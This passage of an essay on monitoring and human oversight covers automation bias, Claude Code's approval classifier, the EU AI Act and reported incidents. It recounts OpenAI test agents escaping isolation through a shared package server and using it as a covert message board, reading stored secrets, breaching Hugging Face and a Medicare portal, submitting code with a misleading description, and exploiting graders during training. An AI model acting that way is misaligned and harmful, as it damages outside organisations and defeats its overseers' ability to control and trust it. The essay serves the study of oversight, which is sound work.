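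The best way to tell whether monitoring reduces errors is to use a measure that the monitoring does not affect. In Gujarat, independent engineers measured the pollution. In Ontario, Urbach and colleagues counted deaths, which hospitals can hardly overlook. A hospital could have the same reviewers check random samples of patient charts, using the same method, before and after it changed its reporting system. If the reviewers found fewer errors while voluntary reports increased, both care and reporting would probably have improved.

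### Preventing errors and managing them

*Error prevention* uses rules, training and physical barriers to stop errors from happening. *Error management* is based on the assumption that some errors will happen anyway, and involves catching them early, limiting the damage and learning from them.

Reducing the number of errors can increase harm if people become worse at catching those that remain. If people make 100 errors a year and catch 90 before they do harm, ten cause harm. Halving the number of errors reduces the harmful ones to five, as does catching 95 per cent instead of 90. But if people who see fewer errors get out of practice and catch only 75 per cent, halving the errors raises the number of harmful ones from ten to 12.5 a year. High-reliability organisations therefore prepare to recover from errors as well as trying to prevent them.

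Cowley, Denyer and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Safety*, studied how people at three oil, gas and petrochemical sites thought about prevention and management. They interviewed 73 people and examined documents on 117 incidents. When workers compared incidents in a structured exercise, they recognised that both mattered, but their ordinary interviews and the official reports concentrated on prevention. A company that learns only from such reports may improve its rules without finding out how an alert operator stopped a small leak from becoming a fire.

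Error management can also hide problems. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied nurses at nine hospitals who encountered almost one problem an hour, such as missing supplies or information. The nurses worked around 93 per cent of these problems and reported only 7 per cent to someone who might remove the cause. Patients received their care, but the next nurse was likely to meet the same problem. A nurse who borrowed supplies from another ward might create a shortage there.

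### Conditions for successful monitoring

These studies suggest four conditions under which monitoring is more likely to reduce errors. Researchers have tested some of them more directly than others.

| Condition | Main evidence | How directly researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The observer does not depend on the people observed | Pollution auditors in Gujarat | In a randomised experiment, but together with other changes |
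| Someone can act on what the observer finds | Workplace inspections | Not separately |
| People can report errors without punishment | Edmondson's hospital units and aviation reporting | Not in an experiment |
| The monitoring continues | Hand hygiene | By comparing units before and after monitoring stopped, but without random assignment |

The Gujarat experiment made auditors independent, paid them fixed fees and repeated their measurements all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could save effort by inventing readings, so independence without checks might fail. To separate the effects, researchers could assign auditors randomly at one group of plants, repeat the measurements at a second and do both at a third.

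The evidence for giving observers the power to act is mostly indirect. The inspectors in the American studies could order employers to fix hazards and fine those who broke the rules, but nobody compared them with inspectors who could only give advice. Barings' internal auditors identified the right problem in 1994, but the bank did not follow their report. Observers would be wrong to act on everything they see, however, because large corrections to random variation make results worse.

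How long monitoring must continue probably depends on what it changes. If an inspection leads an employer to install a guard on a dangerous machine, the guard can prevent injuries for years after the inspector leaves. But caregivers have to decide to clean their hands with every patient, which may be why compliance fell when individual monitoring stopped. None of these studies compared lasting physical changes with repeated habits, so this explanation remains untested.

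Protecting people who report errors can conflict with punishing those who break rules. Inspectors rely partly on the threat of fines, and the same threat would discourage pilots from admitting mistakes. Aviation handles this by offering protection only for unintentional violations and by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect the reports. A hospital or company that uses the same records for learning and for discipline gives staff a reason to leave out their mistakes.

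## Oversight of automated systems

Organisations increasingly give routine work to machines and ask people to monitor them. These people may lose the skill and attention that monitoring requires, or may not have enough time for it. The arrangement may therefore combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement less well than it appears to.

### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation may expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify in advance, which leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

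Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation leaves them with less of it. Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year and its operator used to correct them all by hand. If a new control system handles 99 per cent of them, the operator practises only twice a year, on the problems too difficult for the system. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they learned before it was automated, but their replacements never had those skills.

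Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies in which even motivated people could not stay alert for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. She suggested regular periods of manual control or practice on a simulator.

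A medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) fits her argument. It examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

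### Complacency and automation bias

People who stop responding to false alarms trust a system too little. *Complacency* is the opposite problem, in which people check a system too rarely because it usually works. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's advice instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem that the system did not detect, or to follow wrong advice when they have better evidence.

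In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people supervised an automatic engine monitor while doing two other tasks. They missed more of the monitor's failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. They caught nearly all the failures when supervising was their only task, so the misses came from how they divided their attention. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) found that people with a good but imperfect automated aid made more errors in a simulated cockpit than people with no aid.

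In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple training or instructions do not prevent them. Checking less can be sensible, though. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 cases and each check takes a minute, a person would spend about 167 hours finding one error. Whether to do this checking depends on how much harm the error would do.

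### People and AI compared

An organisation that adds a human reviewer to an AI system needs to know whether the two together make fewer errors than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on this question. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Where the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person tended to make the results worse.

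In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI. One group received only correct advice and scored 84.9 per cent on average. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of its six cases and scored 73.3 per cent. All the doctors were free to reject the advice. The trial had no group without advice, so it did not measure how the doctors would have done alone.

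In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public, who used either a language model or any other sources they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using other sources. This was partly because people gave the models incomplete information, so the study tested how well people obtain advice as well as how well they judge it.

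### How often users approve an agent's requests

An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task by using tools, for example by running commands on a computer. Claude Code, an agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, writes software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default it asked users to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

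Citing Anthropic, Flowhat Blog's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93 per cent of requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Testing whether users check requests requires showing them one that they should reject.

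Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would block a dangerous command. Partway through each tester's session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Anthropic also showed the commands to a *classifier*, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. Testers blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have blocked 943.

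| Who can block a command | Dangerous commands allowed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 910 | 86.4% |
| Classifier alone | 116 | 11.0% |
| Either of them | 110 | 10.4% |
| Only both together | 916 | 87.0% |

Adding a person who could block commands that the classifier allowed would have helped very little. Letting a person overrule its blocks would have removed nearly all of the classifier's benefit, if that person approved commands as readily as the testers did. The testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

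Testers became less careful during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, and a developer working on a company's live database might read requests more carefully. The test alone cannot show how well the classifier tells dangerous commands from safe ones, because a classifier that blocked everything would also have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. However, Anthropic reports in its account of how it built auto mode that the system blocked only about 0.4 per cent of safe actions in real use.

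### Reducing the number of requests

Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A safeguard that interrupts people too often can therefore protect them less than one that rarely interrupts them.

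On 14 August Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. In "auto mode", safe actions go ahead without a request for permission. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

The evidence from real use is encouraging. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

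People might take each request more seriously if they received fewer of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. However, people often reject a plan because they want something different, and knowing that takes less expertise than spotting a dangerous command.

Auto mode still leaves some difficult decisions to people. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. As Bainbridge predicted, the user now sees few ordinary requests and has to judge the unusual ones with less practice and perhaps little knowledge of what the agent has been doing.

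### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measured whether a model could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. But they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages and then to get online, where they looked for help in passing the test.

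OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that shows how many chances its staff had to intervene.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the package server | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
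| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the first alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alerts as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

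Detection worked better than interpretation. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to agents using the package server as a message board. But according to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. At NASA, too, some people had important information, but those in charge did not learn how serious it was.

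The on-call staff's advice is easier to criticise in hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack and the alert might have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot judge whether dismissing this one was reasonable. But the responders had found agents communicating when they should have been isolated, which no version of the test required.

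The repair on 5 and 6 July closed the routes that staff had found, but it did not change the agents' training or remove the impossible tasks that encouraged them to look for others. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

On 19 July the agents kept working while staff investigated. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored OpenAI's security, and took control of the machine beneath the package server. That response time would be quick for many human intruders, but it was slow for these agents.

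After Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming the attacker, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them during its own investigation.

### A loop in the training

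OpenAI's report also describes an amplifying loop that began before the test. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some tasks could not be solved as intended because a file or tool was missing. When an agent found a forbidden way around this and received a good score, training reinforced that behaviour.

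More probing of the system led to more rewards, which led to more probing. OpenAI found that this probing increased during one of the training runs for the model most responsible for the breach. The grader checked the results as designed, but not how the agent had obtained them.

The test then gave the agents more reason to behave this way. It included 198 tasks, 22 per cent of its 898, that no model had solved. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks might therefore have prevented more trouble than adding another alarm, though a task that no model has solved yet may still be possible.

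### OpenAI's new safeguards

After the breach, OpenAI restricted network access and put risky agents in more isolated environments. It also expanded its monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Its earlier monitoring had focused on staff using AI to write code rather than research tests like this one. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

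That claim comes from running a new monitor on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew. The report gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because there are many agents. Suppose a test uses 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would receive 20 false alarms, and ruling them out at 20 minutes each would take almost seven hours.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. This reverses the burden of proof on *Challenger*'s engineers, who had to show that a launch was unsafe. The rule could still weaken if pauses become frequent and expensive, since staff would then have a reason to call doubtful alerts false. OpenAI is working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

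### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

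The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of their edits.

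The METR investigators' scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned safeguards, so the account of who saw each warning, and what they did about it, comes from OpenAI alone. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest when the plants they checked no longer chose or paid them. The METR investigators took no fee, which made them more independent than the Gujarat auditors had been before that change, but OpenAI still decided whether to give them access.

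According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. A common log would also record the incidents that did no harm, which are missing from most research on disasters.

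### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent caused a breach that nobody noticed at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was researching medical spending and first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

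| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the government | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security team saw it | About a day and a half |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | Nine days |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare portal breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company began this review after the Hugging Face breach. Without the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the Medicare one.

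OpenAI then sent its warning on 10 September to an inbox for security reports from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it during a daily check the next afternoon. They started validating it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The agency thus handled an unusual report through its routine procedure. The published accounts do not explain why OpenAI waited almost a month after recording the breach.

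They also do not explain why the portal's own defences missed it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation into this. On 10 November the government published the recommendations of a rapid review but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

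The government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government also plans a new regulator, and that companies reporting promptly can expect some protection from penalties, similar to that given to pilots who report their own mistakes.

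A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have removed most of the 29-day delay, but not the 54 days before it. It might also make companies less willing to search old records, since finding an incident would start the deadline. Protecting those who report promptly reduces that problem, and a duty to monitor would reduce it further.

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee about new internal controls. The minister responsible for the portal asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

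### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. According to the Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report, "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. One model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

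Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed such breaches in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but not what their monitoring had recorded or who first noticed the breaches. Up to about four months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. Without the date of discovery, we can't tell whether Anthropic was slow to detect the breaches or slow to report them.

In a post of 31 August 2026, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This limited the immediate danger, but a pause alone would not show whether staff could detect the same mistake when testing resumed.

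### When AI monitors AI

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents write, so companies increasingly use AI models as monitors. These monitors do not get bored, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier performed as well late in a session as at the start. An AI monitor also has no career to protect and feels no embarrassment about reporting bad news, so it need not have some of the reactions that distort monitoring in organisations.

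However, copies of one model can share the same errors. Anthropic's classifier missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Adding an equally good classifier whose errors were independent would reduce this to about 1.2 per cent, but an identical copy might miss the same 11 per cent. Common causes of failure make a third backup nearly useless for the same reason. Two human inspectors with the same training at least tend to be tired or distracted at different times.

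Choosing a model from another company may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A simple rule that blocks all network access can also fail, but probably not for the same reason as a language model.

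In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". According to a LessWrong discussion of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the main analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a misleading description, but the AI analyst did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

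Wijk and colleagues saw no direct lie and had no specific evidence that either analyst intentionally understated the deception. One case cannot show how often AI analysts are too lenient. But the second review made the error worse, which is a reason to have people check a random sample of cases, including those that AI monitors classify as harmless.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion expects that a single employee may have to handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents, using summaries written by other models. A favourable summary could lead the employee to dismiss a real problem. Bad news similarly disappeared from the corporate memos on their way to top managers, but a company can keep the full transcripts and check them later.

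AI companies can read some of the reasoning behind an agent's actions in its chain of thought, a source of information that no employer has about its staff. Under Goodhart's law, training a system against a monitored signal can make that signal less informative. OpenAI says it therefore keeps the chain of thought from the automated graders that score its models during training. In its August report, OpenAI also plans new reward models that discourage harmful behaviour, but does not specify whether they will be given the chain of thought.

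### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

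Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system, known as automation bias. The research reviewed by Parasuraman and Manzey suggests that awareness alone will do little. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which helps only if both really check. This rule has some exceptions for policing and border control.

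Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's July 2026 article, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", reports that an amendment has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 14 would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents even if it had been in force. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a company puts a system on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. This exemption is based on the assumption that the test stays separate from the outside world.

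Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. According to the paper, the requirement then does harm because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use. It also shifts blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who failed to correct it.

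Green proposed that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all. It should also have to provide evidence that its planned human oversight works, and submit the plan to public review. He objected to assuming that people can oversee algorithms, but did not argue that they never should.

Some researchers reply that better-designed oversight could address much of this criticism. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over one's own actions, and suitable intentions. Under these conditions, an approval button alone does not make someone an effective overseer. A Claude Code user can block a command, but after 50 requests may no longer be paying enough attention to understand it.

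Johann Laux (2023) argued that institutions should plan for the possibility that individual overseers are incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He recommended measures such as limited terms, collective decisions and outside review of the overseers. These measures resemble the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but nobody has shown that they would help people notice an AI system's mistakes.

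A regulator could test this by planting known errors in a system's output and counting how many its overseers catch, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The test would have to use the real overseers at their normal workload, with a safeguard to stop the planted errors from harming anyone. It would also have to count the correct decisions they reverse, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error but make the system useless.
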